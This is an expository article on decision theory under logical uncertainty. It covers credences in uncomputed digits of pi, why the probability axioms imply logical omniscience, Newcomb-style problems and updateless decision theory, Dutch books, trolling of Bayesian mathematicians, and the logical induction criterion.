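# Decision theory under logical uncertainty

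## What does it mean to be uncertain about a logical fact?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will bring about. Most of the theory concerns uncertainty about the world, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. But an agent with limited time and computing power can also be unsure of logical facts, which are truths determined by logic or computation alone, such as whether a very large number is prime or what a program will print. Logical uncertainty is doubt about these facts that comes from limited reasoning rather than missing observations.

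Suppose two tickets each cost $4 and pay $10 if they win. The first wins if a fair coin, already tossed but still covered, shows heads. The second wins if the digit of pi at position 10^100 is even. It seems sensible to buy both, and for the same reason. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and a credence of 1/2 in winning looks right for each ticket. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. If we measure value in dollars, each ticket is worth $5, which is more than its price.

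The second bet, however, doesn't depend on anything random. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) uses this same digit and observes that people give each of its ten possible values a credence of about 1/10. They do so even though it is one particular digit and nobody at the time had proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish the two kinds of doubt using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because a hidden coin toss determined the input. Or they may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it. Thought alone can resolve the second doubt, which is about a logical fact, but not the first.

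This can happen gradually, as when an agent tests whether a large number N is prime. Yuan notes that, by the prime number theorem, a reasonable first credence that N is prime is 1/ln N, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Suppose the agent then divides N by 2, 3 and 5 and gets a remainder each time. Only 8 in every 30 whole numbers pass that test, so the credence rises to about 1 in 61, although the agent has observed nothing new.

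A logical coin is a logical fact that an agent gives credence 1/2 and uses in place of a coin. Whether a fact qualifies depends on the agent and its computing equipment. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), an early discussion of such coins, used the parity of the millionth digit of pi, which anyone can now look up. The trillionth digit is also known. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirms a calculation to 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days. That calculation is still far short of position 10^100, which is more than 85 powers of ten further out.

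Conjectures go out of date as examples too. Garrabrant and colleagues opened with the Riemann hypothesis in 2016, and Anthropic proved it in November 2026. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, is still open. Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics on 3 December 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof of an algebraic analogue, the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which had counted as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. These proofs should presumably raise one's credence in P ≠ NP, but it is unclear by how much. Garrabrant and colleagues asked the same question about a bound on the gaps between primes and the twin prime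 conjecture, and probability theory, the natural place to look for an answer, does not provide one.

### Why the probability axioms leave no room for it

Yuan lists three conditions that make an assignment of probabilities to statements coherent:

- A trivially true statement has probability 1.
- Equivalent statements have the same probability.
- For any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

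Let D be the statement that the digit at position 10^100 is even, and let the agent be certain of the axioms of arithmetic. If D is true, some finite calculation, however long, proves it from those axioms. D and "1 + 1 = 2" then both follow from the axioms, so they are equivalent given the axioms, and by the second condition both have probability 1. If D is false, the same argument gives "not D" probability 1, so by the third condition D has probability 0. Either way, the agent cannot give D probability 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same conclusion through implication. If D is a theorem, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies D, and a coherent agent can never be less sure of a conclusion than of a statement that implies it.

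The agent must be certain of a theorem whether its proof takes two lines or is too long for any computer to finish. The assumption that an agent is certain of every logical truth is called logical omniscience, and the axioms imply it. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

Coherent credences allow one kind of mathematical doubt. Yuan points out that an agent can believe the usual axioms of arithmetic and still be unsure whether they are consistent, because the axioms, if consistent, do not prove that they are. Coherence therefore permits doubt about statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, but it rules out doubt about a digit the agent has not yet computed, which is the kind a reasoner with a slow computer mostly needs.

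An obvious repair is to require the agent to respect an implication only after proving it. Garrabrant and colleagues credit versions of this idea to Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014. The repair removes the contradiction but doesn't determine what the credence should be before the agent finds a proof. The agent could assign a credence of 0.97 to the digit being even, for no reason, without breaking any rule.

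The axioms also matter for learning. An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before learning something. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for updating a prior, an agent that learns E sets its new credence in H to its old credence in H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). For example, someone who learns that a fair die landed on an even number raises their credence that it landed on six from 1/6 to 1/3. An agent already certain of every theorem would learn nothing from a proof.

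### Three rules for choosing

Credences alone do not determine a choice, and decision theorists disagree about how to use them. The standard example of this disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed in print in 1969. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. Box A contains $1,000 in plain view. Box B is closed, and the agent may take either B alone or both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in B if it foresaw that the agent would take only B, and left B empty if it foresaw that the agent would take both.

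Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given that the agent takes only B, B contains the million with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given that the agent takes both boxes, the expected payoff is $11,000, so EDT recommends taking only B.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the rule as U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K). Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does, and its probability is the same whichever action the agent is considering. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that box B is full and that it is empty. Under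 either one, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B. So CDT takes both, and its followers usually leave with $1,000. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 percent chose both boxes and 31 percent chose one.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) began with Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai treats the agent as a program that takes an input and returns an output. A predictor that runs this program, or an equivalent one, gets the same output as the agent. The agent's choice of output therefore also determines the result of the predictor's calculation, so the agent does best in Newcomb's problem by returning "one box".

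In its later form, UDT selects a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. As McAllister (2011) describes it in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent computes EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E) for each policy f, where E ranges over the possible histories of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the agent's credence in that history if it follows f. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility before it looks at any input. When it receives an input, it performs the action that policy assigns.

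What a program returns is a logical fact, and so is the agent's own choice. To fill in M, the agent must therefore judge what would follow if its program returned something that it may not in fact return. A statement about what would follow in such a case is a logical counterfactual. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would supply the needed credences and called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem.

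### Counterfactual mugging

Newcomb's problem separates CDT from UDT and EDT. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced a case that separates UDT from EDT. Omega, a predictor known to be honest and accurate, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. Omega then explains all this to the agent for the first time and asks for the $100.

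Judged ex ante, meaning by the prior, before the agent has observed or computed anything relevant, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. UDT pays. CDT and EDT first take in the news that the coin fell tails, after which paying costs $100 and brings nothing back, so they refuse. Asked before the toss, both would have agreed to pay, a reversal that LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes as dynamic inconsistency. Hardly anyone disputes that an agent able to bind itself in advance should do so. The quarrel is over an agent that never had the chance.

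Refusing to pay is intuitively appealing because the coin didn't land heads. Defenders of paying can reply with a symmetric variant, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which LessWrong credits to Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides ends up $9,900 richer however the coin lands, and one that considers only the side it sees gets nothing. This is a good argument against ignoring unrealised outcomes altogether. It is weaker support for paying in Nesov's version, where an agent that sees tails and pays ends up $100 poorer and would have gained only if the coin had landed heads.

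The advice to pay also doesn't hold under every prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor that gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent expects to meet this predictor with probability p and Omega otherwise, the expected value of paying is $4,950 × (1 − p) and that of refusing is $10,000 × p. Paying is better only when p is below about one third. UDT evaluates policies by the prior, so any error in the prior carries over to its evaluations.

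The same structure can arise without Omega. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob, who can reason perfectly about Alice's habits, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, she can lose nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing the card costs her 25 cents every time. Alice therefore does better on average if she hides a low card, accepting a 25-cent loss to reduce what she would have lost had the card been high.

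### Sleeping Beauty

Agents with copies or erased memories also face uncertainty about which of several identical observers they are. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan. The problem is what credence she should have in heads when she wakes.

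Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were drawn at random from the actual observers in a chosen reference class. If each waking counts as an observer and the class contains only her wakings, the probability of heads stays at 1/2, and the two tails wakings split the other half. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more observers in her position. Three wakings are possible and only one goes with heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead applies UDT to problems of this type. All three approaches are harder to apply if a digit of pi replaces the coin, because one of the two sets of wakings is then logically impossible.

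### What a theory has to supply

An agent that holds the ticket on the remote digit needs credences about the digit before calculating it, a rule for updating those credences as results come in, and a rule for making choices before and after the calculation.

The credences have to reflect frequencies, and they should also be consistent with one another, even when they cannot yet be checked. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, describes an agent that meets an unfamiliar program and must judge, before any proof is available, how likely the program is to cooperate. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent that sees that a program cannot return both 0 and 1 on the same input should give the two possibilities credences that sum to at most 1, well before it can run the program. Their algorithm assigns credences of this sort, but they say that it does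 not make decisions or choose what to think about.

Conditionalization is the natural candidate for a learning rule, but the usual proofs of its merits assume a coherent prior, which already assigns probability 1 to the digit's true value.

Choosing is harder still, because the agent might compute the digit after it forms its plan but before it acts. UDT tells an agent to do what its earlier self would have wanted. Demski and Garrabrant object that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation, and they list logical updatelessness, the extension of UDT to logical facts, as an open problem. Suppose Omega tosses a logical coin. Before the agent calculates the result, agreeing to pay looks as good as it did with the physical coin. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raises the worry that, after the calculation, Omega seems to be demanding money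 because 2 + 2 = 4.

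## Why does learning a theorem not fit the standard rule for updating beliefs?

Suppose the agent holding the ticket on the remote digit of pi finishes the calculation and finds that the digit is even. The ticket is now worth $10 to it rather than $5, but conditionalization, the standard rule for updating beliefs, cannot produce this change. Let T be any theorem and H any hypothesis. A coherent agent has P(T) = 1 before it does any calculation, so it gives "H and not T" probability 0, and P(H and T) equals P(H). Conditionalization divides P(H and T) by P(T), which gives P(H given T) = P(H), so learning T changes none of the agent's credences.

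Scientists do change their minds when they learn logical facts. By 1915 astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein then showed that general relativity entails the extra shift, which counted heavily in favour of general relativity. He had discovered a logical relation between the theory's equations and a shift that was already known. A coherent agent would have been certain of that relation all along, so the discovery could not have raised its credence in the theory. The philosopher Daniel Garber used the case in 1983 to argue that Bayesians need an account of logical learning.

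The other option is to give T a credence below 1. Conditionalization can then raise that credence when the agent learns T, but the credences break the probability axioms. The usual argument for those axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a losing set of bets.

### Is the Dutch book a fair charge?

Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if the agent's own credences make each bet acceptable but the bets together lose money in every possible case. Let D again be the statement that the remote digit is even. An agent with credence 1/2 in D will buy or sell a ticket that pays $10 if D is true for about $5. If D is a theorem, a bookmaker can buy the ticket from the agent for $5 and later collect $10. D is true in every logically possible case, so the agent loses $5 in all of them. If D is refutable, the bookmaker sells the agent the ticket instead.

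But the bookmaker can only know which of these to do by performing a calculation that the agent cannot. Someone who had peeked at the covered coin could take $5 from the agent in the same way, but nobody would conclude from this that the agent's credence of 1/2 in heads was irrational.

An agent with credence 0.6 that the digit is even and 0.6 that it is odd would pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if the digit is even, and $6 for another worth $10 if it is odd. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets, pay out $10 on one of them, and keep $2. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about pi, only that a digit cannot be both even and odd. The agent knows that too, so it could have found its mistake by itself. The agent with credence 1/2 has made no such mistake, and the Dutch book against it shows only that the bookmaker is better informed.

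Another peculiarity of bets on mathematics is that some are never settled. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.3 to a statement A, 0.3 to "not A" and 1 to "A or not A". In the standard Dutch book, a bookmaker buys $10 tickets on A and on "not A" from the agent for $3 each, and sells the agent a $10 ticket on "A or not A" for $10. The agent is then $4 down, but the last ticket pays $10 at once, because a truth table proves the statement. If someone later proves or refutes A, the agent owes $10 and ends up $4 poorer. If the axioms neither prove nor refute A, the agent never has to pay and keeps $6. So unless the bets are guaranteed to be settled, the argument shows only that credences in two incompatible statements must not add up to more than the credence that at least one is true. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, avoids this problem by considering only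 questions that some program can decide.

### Possibilities the agent has not ruled out

Ian Hacking's 1967 proposal starts from a complaint by the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability. As Hacking relates it in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, a reprint of the 1967 paper), a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

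The Dutch book argument treats a loss as certain if it occurs in every logically possible case. Hacking instead considers the personally possible cases, which are those the agent has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. Some of these are logically impossible. For example, an agent who has never seen a proof that there are infinitely many primes may still allow for a largest one. A set of bets then counts against the agent only if it loses in every personally possible case. By this test, the credence of 1/2 in D is acceptable, but the pair of 0.6s is not.

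The philosopher Richard Pettigrew developed the idea into a fuller theory in 2021. It requires a person's credences at a single time to be a weighted average over personal possibilities. This means that each personal possibility can be given a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the credence in any statement is the total weight of the possibilities in which it is true. If no such weights exist, some Dutch book loses money in every personal possibility, and some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every one.

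This norm gets stricter as the agent reasons. For example, an agent may have credences in three statements, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". Before it notices this connection, it has eight possibilities open, one for each way of assigning true or false to the three statements, and the norm permits any credences, even a lower one in C than in A. Once it notices the connection, only four possibilities remain, and its credence in C must be at least as high as its credence in each of A and B, and no higher than their sum. If it then finds that A and B cannot both be true, its credence in C must equal the sum.

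On this account, learning means removing possibilities. Suppose a mathematician sees no connection between two conjectures, A and B, and assigns credences to the four combinations as in the middle column below. She then proves that A implies B. This rules out the second combination (A true, B false), which had a credence of 0.20. She divides the other three credences by 0.80 so that they again add up to 1.

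| Possibility | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| A true, B false | 0.20 | 0 |
| A false, B true | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| A false, B false | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Her credence in A falls from 0.50 to 0.375, and her credence in B rises from 0.40 to 0.50. This is ordinary conditionalization, which works because she had given some credence to a case that turned out to be impossible. Pettigrew shows that an agent who plans to respond in any other way is open to a Dutch book, with some bets placed before the proof and some after.

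Most people don't have exact credences for all four combinations. They might have only the overall figures, 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. Pettigrew's weaker rule for such cases, called superconditioning, requires only that some set of weights fits the old credences and also yields the planned new ones once the agent removes the excluded cases and rescales the rest. For example, the weights 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, in the order of the table, also give 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B, but with them the same proof would lower A to 0.17 and raise B to 0.67. Two people who start with the same credences in both conjectures and see the same proof can therefore end up with very different credences while both following the rule.

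An agent that never reasons never rules anything out, but it can still be irrational under this theory. Hacking had already seen why, and Pettigrew works out the argument using a theorem of I. J. Good's. By an agent's own credences, free information that it will conditionalize on never lowers the expected value of a later choice, and raises it if the information might change the choice. Reasoning isn't free, so an agent ought to reason when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The $4 ticket on the digit is worth $1 in expected profit to an agent that buys it without calculating. An agent that could calculate first would buy only if the digit were even, for an expected profit of 0.5 × $6 = $3, so the calculation is worth up to $2. Savage's bettor is sensible to decline to pay more than that, but declining to spend a cent's worth of effort would be irrational. An agent for which reasoning cost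 nothing would be obliged to know every logical truth, although it might still sensibly leave facts about the world unexamined.

Working out whether a calculation is worth the effort is itself a calculation. MacFie faces a similar regress and simply assumes that the agent's designer can do all the required analysis.

A revised omniscience objection is that the theory still requires certainty about anything true in every open possibility, even though an agent might not realise that it is. Pettigrew replies that agents rule out possibilities through their own thinking, so this can't happen without their noticing. Sudoku is a hard case for that reply. A solver who has read the rules and the clues has arguably ruled out every grid that breaks one of them, and a proper puzzle leaves only one grid. The theory would then require certainty about the solution before the solver has filled in a square.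 To avoid this, one has to say that the solver rules out grids only by working through them, and Pettigrew deliberately leaves it to others to develop a theory of how reasoning rules things out.

Nor does the theory say where the weights should come from, so it still permits the arbitrary credence of 0.97 in D.

### Measuring the incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, start from the same challenge of Savage's, which they take to be how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. They list two earlier strategies. One is to relax the requirement that an agent's credences cover every logical combination of the statements it considers. The other is Good's "statistician's stooge", an assistant who withholds some of the information that identifies a quantity, so that the statistician can treat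 it as an ordinary unknown. For example, a statistician told only that some digit has been picked from a long table can coherently give each value probability 1/10, but must ignore something relevant, namely which digit in the table was picked.

In their own proposal, they keep the axioms, accept that a credence of 1/2 in the remote digit is incoherent, and measure how incoherent it is. They use the rate of incoherence, a measure they introduced in 1999, which is the sure loss a bookmaker could impose on the agent divided by the size of the stakes. Without that division, doubling every bet would make an agent look twice as irrational.

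The simplest scaling divides by the face value of the tickets, which makes the rate of incoherence easy to calculate for a single digit. An agent with credence p in D has a rate of 1 − p if D is a theorem and p if D is refutable. At p = 1/2 the rate is 0.5 either way. At p = 0.9 it is 0.1 if D is a theorem and 0.9 if D is refutable, and the agent doesn't know which is the case. The rate therefore shows how a partly informed agent can be better or worse off, whereas the axioms only distinguish agents that satisfy them from agents that don't. But the agent can't use the rate to decide whether to raise or lower its credence. The most it can do is choose a credence of 1/2, which minimizes the highest rate it could have.

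MacFie runs into the same problem when considering how to judge a method of assigning credences. If the method is judged by its worst case, the best one assigns 1/2 to everything it cannot fully solve. If it is judged on a single statement, the best one gives that statement's truth value, which a designer could write into the program. A useful standard has to average over a class of questions, and somebody has to choose the class and how often each question comes up.

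### The case for calling it ordinary uncertainty

*What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, an online essay, argues that logical uncertainty poses no special difficulty. It compares the digit at position 10^100 with a tossed coin in an opaque box. Each has a definite value, but the agent is uncertain of the digit because it lacks a faster computer, and of the coin because it lacks a way to see through the box. The essay recommends listing two outcomes for the digit, odd and even, giving each probability 1/2, and requiring the agent to be certain only of what it actually knows.

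The standard reply is that there are possible worlds where the coin fell the other way but none where the digit is different. Defenders of the deflationary view can say that this holds the digit to a stricter standard than the coin. Nobody can construct, in full physical detail, a world that matches all of one's observations and in which this particular coin landed differently. Defenders can argue that if a vague idea of such a world is enough for the coin, a vague idea of having misheard which digit the question was about should be enough for the digit.

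Cryptographers already use the standard rule to revise their credence in a logical fact, namely that a particular number is prime. To find the large primes that banks depend on, they pick a number and run a test based on a second number chosen at random. A prime always passes, and a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. A composite number therefore has at most a 4^−50 chance of passing 50 tests, which is less than one in 10^30. If the initial credence that a number near 10^100 is prime is about 1 in 230, Bayes' theorem puts the remaining doubt after 50 passes below one in 10^27.

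The method works because each test includes a real random draw with known probabilities. Nobody has found a comparable test for whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even.

The deflationary view is right about the ticket, but it helps much less with two statements at once. A critic of the essay asks what credence to give P = NP after learning that a certain digit of pi is odd. The essay's defender concedes that this is a different and more complex problem, and listing the two outcomes for one digit does not solve it. The critics also point out that an agent can think freely before deciding to look in the box, whereas thinking about a logical fact is how the agent observes it, and may settle questions the agent never set out to ask. The view therefore supplies a prior for isolated facts that resemble many others, but its learning rule comes from cases where someone has already listed the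 possibilities.

### Leading a mathematician back and forth

One way to fill the gap is to build a single prior over all the sentences of arithmetic, including compounds such as "A implies B", and conditionalize on each theorem when it is proved. The table above does this on a small scale. Abram Demski, in *Is logic epistemically appropriate*, gives a reason for an agent to want such a prior. An agent that expects its later credences to depart from conditionalization also expects them to lead to worse choices, so it has a motive to rewrite itself.

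Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that, under this plan, an adversary can repeatedly drive the agent's credence in an unsettled statement as low or as high as it likes while showing the agent only true theorems. Demski calls this trolling. The main theorem concerns an agent that conditionalizes on the fact that a statement is provable. A simpler version, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns an agent that conditionalizes on the theorem itself. This version covers any computable prior that respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem credence 0.

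Let A be a statement with a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The adversary first looks for a theorem T such that P(T given A) is at most 1/2. Such a theorem must exist. If every theorem had a conditional credence above 1/2, every refutable statement would have a conditional credence below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. Comparing these credences with 1/2 would then separate all provable statements from all refutable ones, which no program that always halts can do.

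The adversary now shows the agent a proof of "A implies T", which is a theorem because T is. Conditionalizing on it keeps every case in which A is false. Of the cases in which A is true, it keeps only those in which T is also true. These carry at most half of A's probability, so the odds on A fall by at least half. The same effect was smaller in the mathematician's table, where P(B given A) was 0.6 and the odds on A fell from 1 to 0.6.

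If each step exactly halves the odds of A, ten steps lower a credence of 1/2 to just under 0.001. The adversary can then raise the credence again by applying the same method to "not A", and twenty steps take it above 0.999. Each step can seem reasonable. For example, the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, by which one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. Learning this might reasonably make someone doubt the axiom, and the adversary keeps choosing consequences of that kind.

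The method also works on statements that someone will later prove, where an agent's beliefs arguably matter more than they do for statements that nobody can ever settle. For example, an agent could sell its ticket on the remote digit for a few cents the day before the calculation shows that the ticket has won.

*You can't beat a troll by predicting it* shows that, at least with Demski's version of the prior, an agent can't protect itself by anticipating the adversary, as a buyer does by discounting samples she knows a salesman has picked. One simple adversary defeats all such priors, even when the agent has far more computing power. It goes through every theorem in turn and proves that A implies it. Each proof multiplies the odds on A by the agent's credence in the new information, given A and everything shown so far. For the odds to stay above some positive level, the prior would have to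 give positive probability to a complete and consistent theory containing all the theorems, which no computable prior can do.

An agent that has already proved the theorems in its own order has nothing left to learn from the adversary, but Demski's main concern is that order. The adversary represents the agent's own theorem prover, which might happen to find proofs in a misleading sequence. The agent would not anticipate this, because it assigns such a sequence probability zero.

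### A prior that resists trolling

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's way around the result, which is to conditionalize on the order in which theorems arrive as well as on their truth.

A random process draws sentences one at a time from a fixed probability distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive probability, and discards any that contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The agent treats the resulting sequence as the order in which it will be shown true sentences. Its credence in A is the probability that A appears somewhere in the sequence. If the seventh theorem it sees proved is T, it conditionalizes on "the seventh sentence in the sequence is T".

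While A remains unsettled, the next announcement could always be A, with a chance of at least μ(A), or "not A", with a chance of at least μ(not A). The credence in A therefore stays between μ(A) and 1 − μ(not A), whatever the adversary proves. If μ(A) and μ(not A) are both 0.01, the credence stays between 0.01 and 0.99. Under Eisenstat's prior, the credence in each sentence also converges to a fixed value, which depends on which sentences the agent eventually learns and not on their order. If the agent eventually learns every theorem of arithmetic, its credences become coherent in the limit.

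These guarantees are weak for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn explanation of the result, points out that the chances in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. For nearly all sentences, the credence can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and an adversary can still swing it widely before it settles.

The more serious drawback is that μ never changes. The agent always expects future announcements to come from the same distribution, however badly that distribution has predicted past ones, so a long run of announcements of one kind does not lead it to expect more of that kind. Keeping μ fixed prevents trolling, but it also stops the agent from learning the patterns that mathematicians rely on. If a million known terms of some sequence were all even, the agent would have no general reason to expect the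 next to be even. Its credence about the remote digit of pi depends on how μ happens to weight the sentences involved, not on how often digits are even.

The consistency check is also weak. It catches only contradictions that a truth table would reveal, and even finding those can take exponential time. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explores adding checks, such as rejecting sequences that contradict the output of a program the agent trusts.

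Demski later questioned whether an agent needs to conditionalize on proofs. *Questioning GLS-Coherence* separates two ways in which an agent can approve of its future credences. The stricter is conditionalization, which requires them to match its present credences conditional on the same evidence. The looser is trust, which requires the agent's present credence in a statement to be p, given that its future credence will be p. Trust is enough for the agent to endorse the plans its future self will make. It implies conditionalization only if the agent can predict exactly how it will respond to each proof, and an agent that hasn't yet done the reasoning usually can't. So an agent could start with a very simple prior and defer to a better process for learning from proofs, if it had one. The leading candidate for that process is a logical inductor, which resists trolling without conditionalizing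 on proofs.

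## How much of the problem does logical induction solve?

A bookmaker who has computed the remote digit of pi can always take money from an agent that has not. A fairer test is whether a bookmaker with limited computing power could keep taking money from the agent forever. Garrabrant and colleagues turned this test into a definition in 2016 by treating an agent's credences as prices in a stock market.

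### Prices, proofs and traders

For every sentence in a formal language, the market offers a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the agent announces a price P_n(A) for each sentence A, and it must buy or sell shares at that price on request. A price of 50 cents represents a credence of 1/2.

A deductive process produces a finite list of theorems each day, and each list includes everything on the previous day's list. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

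A trader is a program that issues buying and selling orders each day. It has to compute them in polynomial time, which means the number of steps on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The orders can depend on all prices so far, including today's, but only continuously, so a trader can't jump from buying a whole share just below 50 cents to selling one at 50. A trader doesn't have to interpret the sentences it trades. For example, one trader compares the price of A with the price of "not not A", buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other.

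Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by the value of its holdings in every open case, meaning every case that the published theorems do not rule out by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. This resembles Hacking's test, with the published theorems determining what is still possible. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all open cases, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

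Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day may lose a few dollars before the theorem appears on the list, but afterwards it gains 50 cents a day. Its gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, so it exploits the market.

The agent with credence 1/2 in D, the statement that the digit of pi at position 10^100 is even, can lose money to a trader that has the truth value of D written into its program. The trader stops profiting once a proof appears and the price moves to the right value, so the loss is limited, and the logical induction criterion allows it.

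The definition also covers bets that nobody ever settles. In the ordinary Dutch book, an agent that priced both A and "not A" at 30 cents could avoid a loss if the axioms neither proved nor refuted A. Under this definition, a trader that buys one share of each pays 60 cents for holdings worth $1 whether A is true or false, and the 40-cent gain counts immediately, even if nobody ever decides A.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

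Suppose a market has one sentence and one trader, which buys 0.6 − p shares when the price is p, so it buys below 0.6 and sells above. The algorithm looks for a price that stays the same when the number of shares the trader would buy is added to it. At a price of 0.5, the trader buys 0.1 shares, which would raise the price to 0.6. At 0.6 the trader doesn't buy or sell, so the algorithm chooses that price.

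With many sentences, the same adjustment turns each list of prices into another list, and the algorithm raises any price below $0 to $0 and lowers any price above $1 to $1. Because the trader's orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot gain, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The algorithm approximates such a list by trying lists of fractions until the trader's possible gain on day n is at most 2^−n dollars. Over all days, these gains total at most $1.

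There are infinitely many polynomial-time traders, so the algorithm combines them into one. It lists them and lets trader k start on day k. It runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget, and shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than the copy has left. It then adds up the orders, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b), so the copies together can lose at most $2.

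If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains, and the others could not cancel them because they can lose only $2 in total. The combined trader would then also exploit the market. But the algorithm chooses prices at which the combined trader never gains more than $1, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

Continuity matters because orders and prices depend on each other. For example, a share in the sentence "this sentence's price on day n is below 50 cents" is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, no price would balance the market. Traders whose orders change continuously with the price can't go from buying to selling without passing through a price at which they do neither. Given one such sentence for each day, a logical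 inductor's prices converge to 50 cents, and come so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing whether they are above or below it.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their theorems by describing a trader that could exploit any market without the property in question.

The price of each sentence A converges to a fixed value, P_∞(A). If the price kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents a round and never holding more than one share. This convergence is how a logical inductor resists trolling, because an adversary that controls the order of the proofs may push a price up and down many times but not forever.

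The limiting prices are coherent. The price of every theorem converges to $1, and the price of every refutable sentence converges to $0. If two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between $0 and $1.

A program can easily give every theorem its correct final price by pricing every sentence at $0 and raising it to $1 on the day its proof appears. The more useful results about logical induction concern prices before the proof. Let A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on be theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time. Then P_n(A_n), the price of A_n on day n, converges to $1, however long after day n the proof of A_n appears. For example, a program might always return 0, 1 or 2 although nobody can prove this in general. The sentence "the program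 returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is quick to write even if running the program on that input would take centuries. From some day onwards, the price of each day's sentence stays close to $1, even if nobody has run the program on that input.

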